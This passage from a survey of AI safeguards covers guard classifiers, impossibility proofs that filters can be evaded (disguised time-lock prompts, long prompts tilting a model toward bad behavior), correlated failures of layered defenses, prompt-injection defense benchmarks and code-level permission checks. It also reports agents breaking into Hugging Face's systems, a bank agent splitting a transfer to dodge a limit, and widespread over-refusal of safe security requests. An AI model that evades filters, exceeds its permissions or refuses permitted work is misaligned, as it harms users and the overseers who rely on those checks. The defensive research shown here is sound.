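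The guards' internal activations did contain the missing distinction. A direction computed from other pairs ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly. The same edit to a tool the agent never called had almost no effect, so the direction wasn't simply detecting missing text. The direction was also nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content, which helps explain why training on one kind of harm may not help with the other. However, these pairs cover only incomplete tool descriptions, and an unauthorized payment might produce quite different activations.

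### Training classifiers on action records

Jiao and Anderson trained probes on records from six benchmarks and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe labels. The best probe scored 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the strongest open guard. Most of this advantage depended on the probe having seen similar records in training. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe scored 65.7 and the guard 61.1. On TraceSafe, the benchmark that supplied the pairs with edited tool descriptions, the probe fell from 86.5 to 48.3 when TraceSafe was left out of its training data.

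Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a guard to choose the relevant rules before judging a record. It reads short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of those that seem to apply, and then gives a verdict. The training set has more than 20,000 synthetic records, each paired with a policy. The researchers compared the guard with 19 other systems on 7,369 records from six benchmarks, using the F1 score for unsafe records.

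Guards made for chat averaged between 20 and 42, guards trained for agents or custom policies between 77 and 80, and the new guard 88. The best general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 84. Based on the published counts, a guard that flagged every record would average 79.8, slightly more than any of the existing agent guards. It would score this high because 74% of the records were unsafe, including every record in one benchmark. The new guard beats this baseline on average but not on the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, where it scored 62.8 and flagging everything would score 79.1.

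Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, instead trained a small guard on 1,000 safety cases, presenting the same cases as prompts, replies, conversations, records of one agent and records of several agents. Training made the guard's internal representations of the same case more similar across formats, and penalized the guard when its confidence didn't match its reliability across them. The table gives F1 scores on one benchmark of action records and two benchmarks of written policies.

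| Guard | ATBench (action records) | PolicyGuardBench (policies) | DynaBench (policies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, before the new training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| The same guard after training | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B, made for agents | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard 4B, made for policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

The trained guard was less specialized than PolicyGuard, which did very well on its own benchmark but failed almost completely on action records. The trained guard also kept nearly all its accuracy on ordinary prompts and replies. But its score of 66.4 on ATBench should be read with the same caution as before, because flagging everything scores 66.7 when half the records are unsafe, as they were in the version Jiang and colleagues used. Pham and colleagues note that their training data is synthetic and may simplify what real agents do.

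Scores also depend heavily on how researchers present a record to a guard. On ATBench, Qwen3Guard 4B scored 8.3 in Pham's tests and 58.3 in Jiang's, and AgentDoG scored 71.1 and 87.9. An operator can't compare guards using scores from different papers, even when the benchmark has the same name.

*ATBench* (2026) consists of complete records, each with a single verdict, so it measures whether a guard can recognize harm afterwards. The guard in *ToolSafe* (2026) judges each proposed call before it runs, when it can still stop the email with the customer file. Using the request and the history so far, it first assesses whether the request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, then whether the call is safe.

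## What has been proved about the limits of learned defenses

The failure rates so far come from experiments on particular models, and better training might lower any of them. Some researchers have tried to prove that a whole class of defenses must fail somewhere, however good the training. Each proof applies to a real agent only if its assumptions hold for that agent.

### A badly behaved component and Bayes' rule

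Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two components, one badly behaved and one well behaved. If P(*s*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *s*, then

P(*s*) = α P₋(*s*) + (1 − α) P₊(*s*)

where P₋ is the bad component, P₊ is the good one, and α is the weight of the bad one before anybody enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 to +1 on some behavior, such as politeness.

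A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt *s*,

odds of the bad component = α / (1 − α) × P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)

Suppose the odds of the bad component relative to the good one start at 1 to 1,000, and the prompt contains ten independent pieces of evidence, each twice as probable under the bad component. Together they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten more pieces raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. If the bad component were a thousand times rarer, with starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, it would take twenty pieces to reach about even odds, only ten more than before. Text more typical of the good component lowers the odds in the same way.

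The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be greater than zero. In text typical of the bad component, each further sentence must add more than some fixed amount β, on average, to the logarithm of the odds, however long the text already is. And the bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Then for every ε > 0 there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and the number of sentences needed is at most about

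(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

If the bad component starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, each sentence doubles those odds, and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 15 sentences. The proof relies on evidence accumulating at a steady rate while the starting disadvantage, log(1/α), stays fixed, so a long enough text overcomes any disadvantage. Once the bad component has nearly all the weight, the model behaves almost exactly like that component.

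Other safeguards only lengthen the adversarial prompt. If the developer samples *n* replies and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows by log(*n*)/β, so choosing among 1,000 replies adds ten sentences in this example. Under further conditions, safety text at the start of the context raises the bound in proportion to the text's length.

### Is a model such a mixture?

Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, so the split itself assumes very little. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the parts of a language model correspond to different sources of training text. The stronger assumptions are that more text can always provide further evidence distinguishing the two parts, and that the bad part stays bad whatever text comes before it.

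The theorem's conditions exclude Defense A from the earlier comparison, which fails 1% of the time on every wording. Its chance of harm is nonzero, but no prompt raises that chance. A long run of *n* bad sentences has probability 0.01ⁿ, which is far too low for the run to come from a component with a fixed positive weight. Wolf and colleagues summarize their result as covering any behavior with a finite probability, within the limits of their framework, and the summary would be false without that last phrase.

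Real models probably lie closer to the mixture than defense A does, since they readily continue in the style of their context. The evidence is indirect because nobody can extract the components of a real model. As a stand-in, the researchers used a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to display a bad behavior. Their estimates of α ranged from about one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion across the behaviors they studied, but β was so large that a few sentences were enough. In the main test, the estimated handicap was about three sentences, and the model's behavior deteriorated at roughly that length. A standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. These results fit the theory, but a model that simply imitates its context would produce much the same curve without being a mixture in the required sense.

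The estimated β was about five times higher in the chat model than in the pretrained model it came from. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that refusal training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. They also note that limiting prompt length could in theory be a safeguard. With a handicap of three sentences, the limit would be too short for an office agent to do its work.

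The framework fits agents less well than chatbots because it gives every sentence a fixed score. The harm of a tool call that emails the customer file depends on whether the call was authorized, so the call has no fixed score.

### A filter with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) do not use the mixture in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They use cryptography to answer whether a separate filter can screen prompts for a model that the filter's builders can query but not inspect.

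Let the model *M* take about *t* steps to produce a token. Innocent users draw their prompts from a distribution *G* with plenty of random variation. The filter *F* has to let most of these prompts through. Harmful requests make up only a small share of all possible requests.

The main assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to make but take about *t* steps, one after another, to solve. In the standard example, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can use a shortcut, but nobody has found one that works without them. Extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have relied on this for decades without a proof, and a large quantum computer could break this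 particular puzzle.

Given the assumption, for every *M* and *G* there exist a modified model *M*′ and a source *G*′ of disguised harmful prompts. *M*′ answers a disguised request almost exactly as *M* would answer the undisguised one, and it behaves identically to *M* on nearly all innocent prompts. Yet for every filter that runs in far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1,

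|P(*F* blocks a prompt from *G*) − P(*F* blocks a prompt from *G*′)| ≤ δ

where δ shrinks toward zero as the cryptographic numbers get longer. A filter that blocks 0.05% of innocent prompts would thus block at most 0.05% + δ of the disguised ones. Changing its threshold wouldn't help, because the two rates would move together.

The proof uses a prompt that looks ordinary except for a puzzle, which must be solved to recover the harmful request. *M*′ has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. A fast filter that could tell such prompts from innocent ones would also be a fast way to learn something about the puzzle's solution, which the assumption rules out.

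This explains why a filter with fewer resources is at a disadvantage. However well trained, it can't finish the computation that determines whether the prompt is harmful. Operators usually accept this gap because a large filter adds cost and delay to every message. The revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies deploy.

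However, the theorem applies to a much wider gap in computing power between filter and model than is usual in practice. If ε were one half and *t* a million, it would cover only filters limited to well under a thousand steps, while a guard with a tenth of the model's computing power would have 100,000. Ball and colleagues therefore go further than the theorem when they conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) also goes too far when it says that any safety system with fewer resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

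### A specially built model and ordinary traffic

Under the theorem, every model *M* has a modified version *M*′ that fast filters can't protect. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, warn that this doesn't mean that any given deployed model is vulnerable, because somebody has to build *M*′ as a new wrapper around *M*.

For the same reason, the theorem implies very little about ordinary traffic. *M*′ almost never enters its harmful mode by accident. A filter that can't detect any disguised prompts might still block 95% of the harmful requests that people write in plain words, and the theorem gives no figure for how often people would send disguised ones.

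Ball and colleagues accept that their model may look contrived, but reply that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial have led to real losses, such as the more than $60 million lost in the 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts. They argue more persuasively that many commercial models are closed to outsiders, and a regulator who can only send prompts to a model cannot rule out that it is an *M*′. This is a good reason to give auditors access to the weights, even if no current developer would build such a model.

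According to Quanta Magazine, researchers later exploited a similar resource gap to get past the safeguards of several commercial models. Their results are evidence against those particular safeguards. The theorem applies to every sufficiently fast filter, but only when the filter protects a model built to defeat it.

Some of the classifiers described earlier fall outside the theorem. A probe reads the protected model's activations, which the filter in the theorem can't do. An exchange classifier also sees the reply. Ball and colleagues prove a separate result for that case, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But they also invent the standard of harm for that proof, and applying it takes far longer than the filter can run. They point out that if harm is easy to recognize in an output, the filter is trivial to build. An unapproved address in an email call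 is an example of harm that is easy to recognize.

### A wrapper that leaves safe prompts alone

A defense can also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on defenses of this kind. Let *X* be the space of possible prompts and *f*(*x*) a score for how unsafe the model's response to *x* is. A prompt is safe if *f*(*x*) is below a threshold τ. The wrapper *D* replaces each prompt *x* with *D*(*x*) before the model receives it. The operator would like *D* to be

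- continuous, so that a slight change in *x* changes *D*(*x*) only slightly;
- utility-preserving, so that *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe *x*;
- complete, so that *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every *x*.

No wrapper has all three properties if the prompt space is connected (all in one piece), *f* is continuous, and both safe and unsafe prompts exist. The space must also satisfy a mild technical condition about separating distinct points. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but Lean can't check whether real prompts satisfy them.

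The proof uses the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and τ = 0.5, so prompts below 0.5 are safe. The wrapper leaves safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because safe prompts come arbitrarily close to 0.5 and the wrapper is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper isn't complete. The same reasoning proves the general case. In a connected space, the safe region must have a boundary point that isn't itself safe, and a continuous wrapper must leave that point unchanged.

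The same example shows that the failure can be mild. The wrapper *D*(*x*) = min(*x*, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and lowers every unsafe prompt to exactly 0.5. An operator who needs scores strictly below 0.5 can use min(*x*, 0.49) instead, but this also alters the prompts between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues say that if the model's behavior at the threshold is benign, the theorem is true but harmless.

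They also prove that a whole region stays unsafe if the score rises steeply enough. Let *z* be a boundary prompt that the wrapper leaves unchanged. A prompt *x* stays unsafe if

*f*(*x*) > τ + ℓ(*K* + 1) × distance(*x*, *z*)

where *K* limits how much the wrapper stretches distances and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes along the wrapper's own moves. If the wrapper moves prompts in the directions where the score changes fastest, no prompt meets this condition.

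To test the formula, the researchers measured scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid of 82 cells, which varied in how indirect the request was and how much authority it claimed. They then calculated the effect of a wrapper that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of steepest improvement. The formula predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. However, the wrapper was very poor, raising the number of unsafe cells from 66 to 68. The test therefore supports the formula but doesn't show that a good wrapper would leave much harm behind. The theorem doesn't cover wrappers that can jump, and these reduced the number of unsafe cells to 3 with jumps of up to five grid steps and to 0 with jumps of up to eight.

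### Does text have a boundary?

Prompts are sequences of tokens, with no gradual path from one to the next. If they are treated as separate points, the theorem doesn't apply, because the space they form isn't connected. Every wrapper on that space is continuous. For example, if there are only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, a wrapper can send both to the safe one and have all three properties.

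Bhatt and colleagues offer two replies. One is that scores measured on a finite set of prompts can always be extended to a continuous function on a connected space. This is true, but the boundary point may then lie between real prompts and not correspond to any text that someone could send.

Their other reply is a theorem about finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and turns every unsafe prompt into a safe one, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Suppose the wrapper turns an unsafe prompt *u* into a safe prompt *v*. Because it leaves *v* unchanged, both *u* and *v* become *v*. The result is correct, but such a defense is meant to replace dangerous prompts with safe ones. In practice, an operator who wants a record of attacks has to log prompts before the wrapper changes them.

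The theorem doesn't cover a guardrail classifier that can reject inputs. Such a classifier returns a verdict instead of a new prompt, and that verdict jumps from allow to block with a slight increase in score. Bhatt and colleagues explicitly exclude rejecting classifiers, output filters and safety training, although their introduction names input classifiers among the defenses with the structure they study. They extend the theorem to chains of tools, but only if the whole chain returns every safe prompt unchanged, which an agent that searches files and sends email doesn't do.

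### A harm level that never reaches zero

In July 2026, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026), considered training and filtering together. They start from the point that training which reweights replies leaves every reply possible that was possible before. They then add a filter that may query the model at most *q* times per prompt, for example by drawing *q* replies and choosing one. Their claim is that for each *q* there is a constant *c* greater than zero such that

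harmful rate with any such filter ≥ *c*

This claim is too broad as stated, because a filter that always returned the same refusal would have a harmful rate of zero. The claim requires a filter that must return one of the model's own replies, and even then *c* can be very small. Suppose each reply to some prompt independently has a 10% chance of being harmful and the filter classifies every reply correctly. The filter fails only if all *q* replies are harmful, which has a probability of 0.01% for four replies and 10⁻¹⁶ for sixteen.

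Dutt and colleagues also sketch proofs for filters that are worse at recognizing harm. One gives a lower bound proportional to *d*/*m*, where *d* measures how complicated the set of harmful replies is and *m* is the number of queries. This bound also falls toward zero as *m* grows. The theory therefore supports a positive minimum for each fixed number of queries, but not a single positive minimum that holds for every number of queries.

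The experiments are meant to show such a lasting minimum. The table gives the share of replies labeled harmful when the filter drew several replies and kept the one with the lowest risk score.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super 70B | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe these rates as leveling off above zero. That is a fair description of the smallest model's rate, but the largest model's rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 queries and might have kept falling with more.

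The labels are a bigger problem. A fixed rule counted a reply as harmful if it contained signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions or the vocabulary of software exploits, unless a strong refusal outweighed them. Many of the prompts were about cybersecurity, where a sound explanation of how to defend a system can contain both. If every reply to a prompt uses such words, the measured rate stays above zero even if none of them would help anyone do harm. The rule can also miss a harmful reply that avoids the vocabulary. The filter in the table also picked replies by keywords, so it was weak and likely to share the rule's errors. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they used heuristics instead of human judgment and that their figures aren't definitive lower bounds. A more convincing test would use human labels, a trained classifier and the option of refusing.

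### "Cannot be zero" and "cannot be very small"

A proof that a failure rate can't be zero allows any positive rate. For a service that handles a million requests a day, one failure in a thousand requests means a thousand failures a day, while one in a trillion means one failure in about 2,700 years. None of these four works gives a lower bound for a deployed system high enough to rule out the smaller rate. Dutt and colleagues leave their constant unspecified, and the basic theorem of Bhatt and colleagues requires only a single prompt at the threshold.

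Wolf et al. and Ball et al. prove worst-case results. They show that prompts exist on which the defense fails badly, but they don't estimate how often anyone would send one. A low average failure rate is consistent with both theorems, but it offers little assurance against an attacker who is looking for those prompts. This is particularly true if Wolf et al.'s assumptions hold, because making the bad behavior a thousand times rarer then lengthens the required prompt only slightly.

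There are also positive theorems. Marinov and Fitzgerald describe a 2020 result by Goldwasser and colleagues about a classifier that may answer "I don't know". For any target δ above zero, given enough labeled examples, the classifier abstains on at most a fraction δ of ordinary inputs. On adversarial inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either answers correctly or abstains. The main condition is that the true boundary between the classes belongs to a known family of limited complexity.

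The simplest such family consists of cutoffs on a single score. The classifier accepts everything up to the highest-scoring safe example, rejects everything from the lowest-scoring unsafe example upward, and abstains in between. It is never wrong when it answers, even on an input an attacker chose. After *n* random examples, the chance that a new input from the same source falls in the gap is at most 2/(*n* + 1), which is 0.1% for 1,999 examples.

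For harmful requests in ordinary language, nobody has identified a family of rules that would satisfy the condition.

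## Using the defenses together

Every learned defense fails some of the time, so developers use several at once, hoping that one will stop a harmful request that another misses. This helps less when the defenses fail on the same inputs.

### What another layer adds

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they fail on exactly the same requests, the three together still miss 10%, and two of them are useless. For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation:

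P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures on the same inputs. If each layer misses 10%, they miss 1% together at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and 10% at 1. Even at 0.5, the second layer stops 45% of what the first lets through.

Layers built in different ways can still fail together, because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are hard, and each of three layers misses 55% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests overall. Even if the layers fail independently on any given request, all three miss about 1.7% of harmful requests, about 17 times the 0.1% expected under full independence.

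False refusals add up across layers because any one layer can block a request. If three layers each block 1% of harmless requests, the stack blocks nearly 3% if their mistakes are independent, but only 1% if they all block the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but the assembled stack refused 83%.

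### Why learned layers miss the same things

Guards and agents are often trained on similar text, and every layer may process the same message. Some guards, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, are also closely related to the model they protect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was about 2 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and it was also higher for more accurate models. This is only indirect evidence about guards. A guard has two possible verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. The operator instead needs to know how often both are wrong at once.

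Combining guards also has a limit, however different they are. *What Can Be Enforced?* applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics. For any given information and miss rate, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks, and no combination of guards that uses only that information can do better. Real guards probably fall well short of this limit, so combining them can still help. But adding more guards that read the employee's message won't establish whether the recipient is really the firm's auditor, which a single lookup in a register would.

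*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) draws a similar conclusion for safety research as a whole. It recommends prioritizing techniques whose failures are largely uncorrelated with those of the leading techniques.

### Measurements of shared failure

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much the failures of agent safeguards overlap. The test used 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the action for character patterns. The other four layers were language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models). In the table, an action counts as missed unless a layer blocked it outright. The percentages, and the rates expected if the layers failed independently, are calculated from Yang's counts.

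| Layers | Missed by all | Expected if independent | Worth this many independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 9.5% | 2.1% | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 6.3% | 1.5% | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 5.7% | 1.9% | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 3.4% | 0.03% | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.86 |
| Rules and Opus | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.4% | 0.004% | 2.77 |

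The last column is

*n* = log P(all miss) / log *g*

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. It gives the number of independent layers, each missing a share *g*, that would miss as much as the real stack.

Of the 61 dangerous actions that Opus missed, Sonnet also missed 53, while the rules missed only 7. Four judges together gave less protection than two independent layers would have. Using judges from different companies helped little. A DeepSeek model was tested on two of the three collections of actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

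A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it improved the combined defense. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. An operator choosing a new layer should therefore test it on what the existing layers let through.

The rules probably performed better here than they would elsewhere. Yang also developed the rule layer, and 473 of the 560 dangerous actions came from collections that the developers had used to tune or extend it. On the other 87, which mostly involved cloud systems, the rules missed 52.9%. On 558 risky commands from another research team, the rules missed 431, and their overlap with the judges was about midway between none and complete. Yang's formal test did not establish independence even on the main data, and nobody deliberately tried to get past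 the layers.

The results also depend on what happens after a layer refers an action to a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if it doesn't, which is the rate a firm with no reviewers would get.

Yang couldn't determine why the judges failed together. Differences in difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on how Yang measured difficulty. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards around an older chat model against deliberate attempts to get past them, and found that difficulty mattered more. Controlling for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71% of the association among safeguards other than the guard model. No pair's failures were detectably more correlated than those of two runs of the same test with no safeguard,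 which had a correlation of 0.62. The safeguards were therefore far from independent, but the overlap may have come mostly from the requests.

### Ten models on security work

These studies measure layers that researchers could switch on and off, but a customer of a commercial model gets all of its layers at once. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested seven closed and three open-weight models with all their layers together, through the services that customers use.

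The benchmark has 430 tasks, each built around software with a known vulnerability. Each task contains three separate requests: to find and explain the flaw, to demonstrate it, and to turn it into a working attack. This gives 1,290 requests per model. Explaining a flaw always counts as safe, and building an attack always counts as risky. Demonstrations can be either, so three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4 by how much work a correct answer would leave for an attacker. Ratings of 1 and 2 count as safe, which gives 587 safe and 703 risky requests in total. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a demonstration was safe or risky 82% of the time.

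Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. All five refused every request for a demonstration, including the 157 safe ones. GPT-6 Astra, at the low end of the range, refused almost no other safe requests. Claude Opus 5.5, at the high end, also refused about half of the requests to explain a flaw.

The other two closed models refused less often but were hardly better at telling safe requests from risky ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the safe demonstrations (93%) than the risky ones (76%). GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the safe ones and 13% of the risky ones. The open-weight models refused at most 10 of their 1,290 requests. On the requests whose answers Saebo and colleagues could check automatically, the open-weight models succeeded at 62% to 68% of the safe ones and 59% to 64% of the risky ones.

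Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a single score:

refusal quality = share of safe requests accepted + share of risky requests refused − 1

A rule based only on the type of request, accepting every request to explain a flaw and refusing everything else, would score 0.733 on this benchmark. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored slightly lower, at 0.724.

False refusals can hurt defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models in its response, but they refused to help with critical defensive work, so the company switched to open-weight models.

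Provider filters and fallbacks, in which the service switches to another model, accounted for 5,586 of the 5,614 refusals by closed models, or 99.5%. The model itself declined in the other 28 cases. The benchmark therefore tests the whole deployed system, and its results can't be credited to refusal training alone, nor do they show that the training was weak. The researchers stopped each run when a filter acted, so nobody knows what the model would have done next. They also counted every fallback as a refusal, although a real user might have received help from the replacement model.

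Some filters acted late. GPT-6 Astra's refusals were nearly all immediate, while Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it. In 12 cases involving Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent's files already contained a working demonstration or attack when the refusal came. A filter that reads the whole session has more evidence, but the agent may do the harm before that evidence is clear.

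Saebo and colleagues also tested five of the models on 50 of the tasks with one of four realistic user contexts, such as coursework or defensive work, placed before the request. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed little. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but the share of safe requests it accepted fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the context. Nearly all of its refusals in the main test came from fallbacks, so the added context probably made the provider's filter flag more requests. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

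The same kind of statement made one system less helpful and another less safe. The smallest changes involved two or three requests and could be chance, since each model was run only once, but the largest involved 12 requests for Opus 5.5 and 26 for GPT-5.6 Terra, which are harder to attribute to chance.

### Four kinds of defense on the same tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses against prompt injection. The 60 tasks cover shopping, software projects and everyday errands, and average about seven steps. In every task, the agent must change its plan and follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a shop's notice that it has emailed a verification code. Combining the tasks with 28 planted instructions gave 560 attack cases.

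The table gives the results with GPT-4o as the agent, except those for Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions in data.

| Defense | Type | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
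| ProtectAI | Filtering | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filtering | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filtering | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Alignment | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | System-level | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | System-level | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | System-level | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool call, and Spotlighting marks outside text as untrusted. Both left the agent useful but stopped few attacks. The classifiers ProtectAI and PIGuard scan tool results, and they blocked helpful instructions along with planted ones. PromptGuard2 discards the whole tool result when it detects an attack, so the agent also loses the information it needed.

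On the newer benchmark, CaMeL stopped every attack only because the agent completed no tasks. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, which works when the steps are predictable. On the older AgentDojo benchmark, where only 6 of 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

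Most of the system-level defenses in the table are only partly structural. In Tool Filter, a model chooses the permitted tools at the start of a task, and in Progent, a model writes and updates the permissions. Code then enforces those choices. The enforcement worked, but the models wrote policies that ruled out steps the task later required. DRIFT, which some of the same researchers built, lets a validator approve departures from the plan, and it preserved the most usefulness of the four.

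Meta SecAlign had the best balance, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that training may be the more practical approach. They may be right, but the base model's attack success rate of 11.9% is a poor baseline for SecAlign's 9.0%. The base model, Llama 3.3, completed only 10% of the tasks without any attack, and an agent that gets stuck early may never reach the planted text.

The attacks were also weak by current standards. Only 0.9% of them succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no added defense, and the model completed 70.7% of its tasks under attack. Li and colleagues reported detailed results for older models because developers have probably trained newer ones on such attacks. They told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that real products use. They tested each defense alone, so the results don't show how well a combination would work.

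### What code can guarantee

A permission check offers a real guarantee if it runs on every action, nobody can tamper with it, and it is simple enough to verify.

Information-flow checks also consider where an instruction came from. The software labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and tracks those labels as the agent works. If the agent reads a supplier's document, anything derived from that document counts as untrusted and can't be used to authorize a sensitive action, such as sending a file outside the firm. If the labels are right and the check covers every route to the action, text planted in the document can't trigger it, however persuasive the text is.

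*What Can Be Enforced?* gives a precise account of which policies such a gate can enforce. A violation has to become definite at some particular action, so that the gate can block it, and the gate must be able to recognize that point from its memory and the facts available to it. A daily limit on payments to one recipient qualifies. The gate keeps a running total and allows a payment only if

paid so far today + new payment ≤ limit

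A limit of this kind would have stopped the simulated bank agent that split its transfer in two. A ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission is another such limit. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not qualify, because when the payment goes out, nobody knows whether the confirmation will come. A ban on emailing personal data to outsiders only partly qualifies, because code can check the address but recognizing personal data takes judgment.

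### Rules that people write in advance

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a real policy can be enforced in code. The study covered three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Of 126 requirements that applied to the agents' behavior, code could enforce 93, or 74%. The share was 94% for the car assistant and 60% for the medical records assistant. For 88 of the 93, simple checks were enough, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

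The researchers then ran the agents with and without these checks. The system prompt contained the full policy in both cases.

| Agent and model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

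There were no violations with the checks on, because the researchers counted only violations that the code could detect, and the code blocked all of them. More surprisingly, usefulness didn't fall. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical records, but not for the airline. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the rule and can try a permitted alternative, whereas an unchecked agent finishes with the wrong result.

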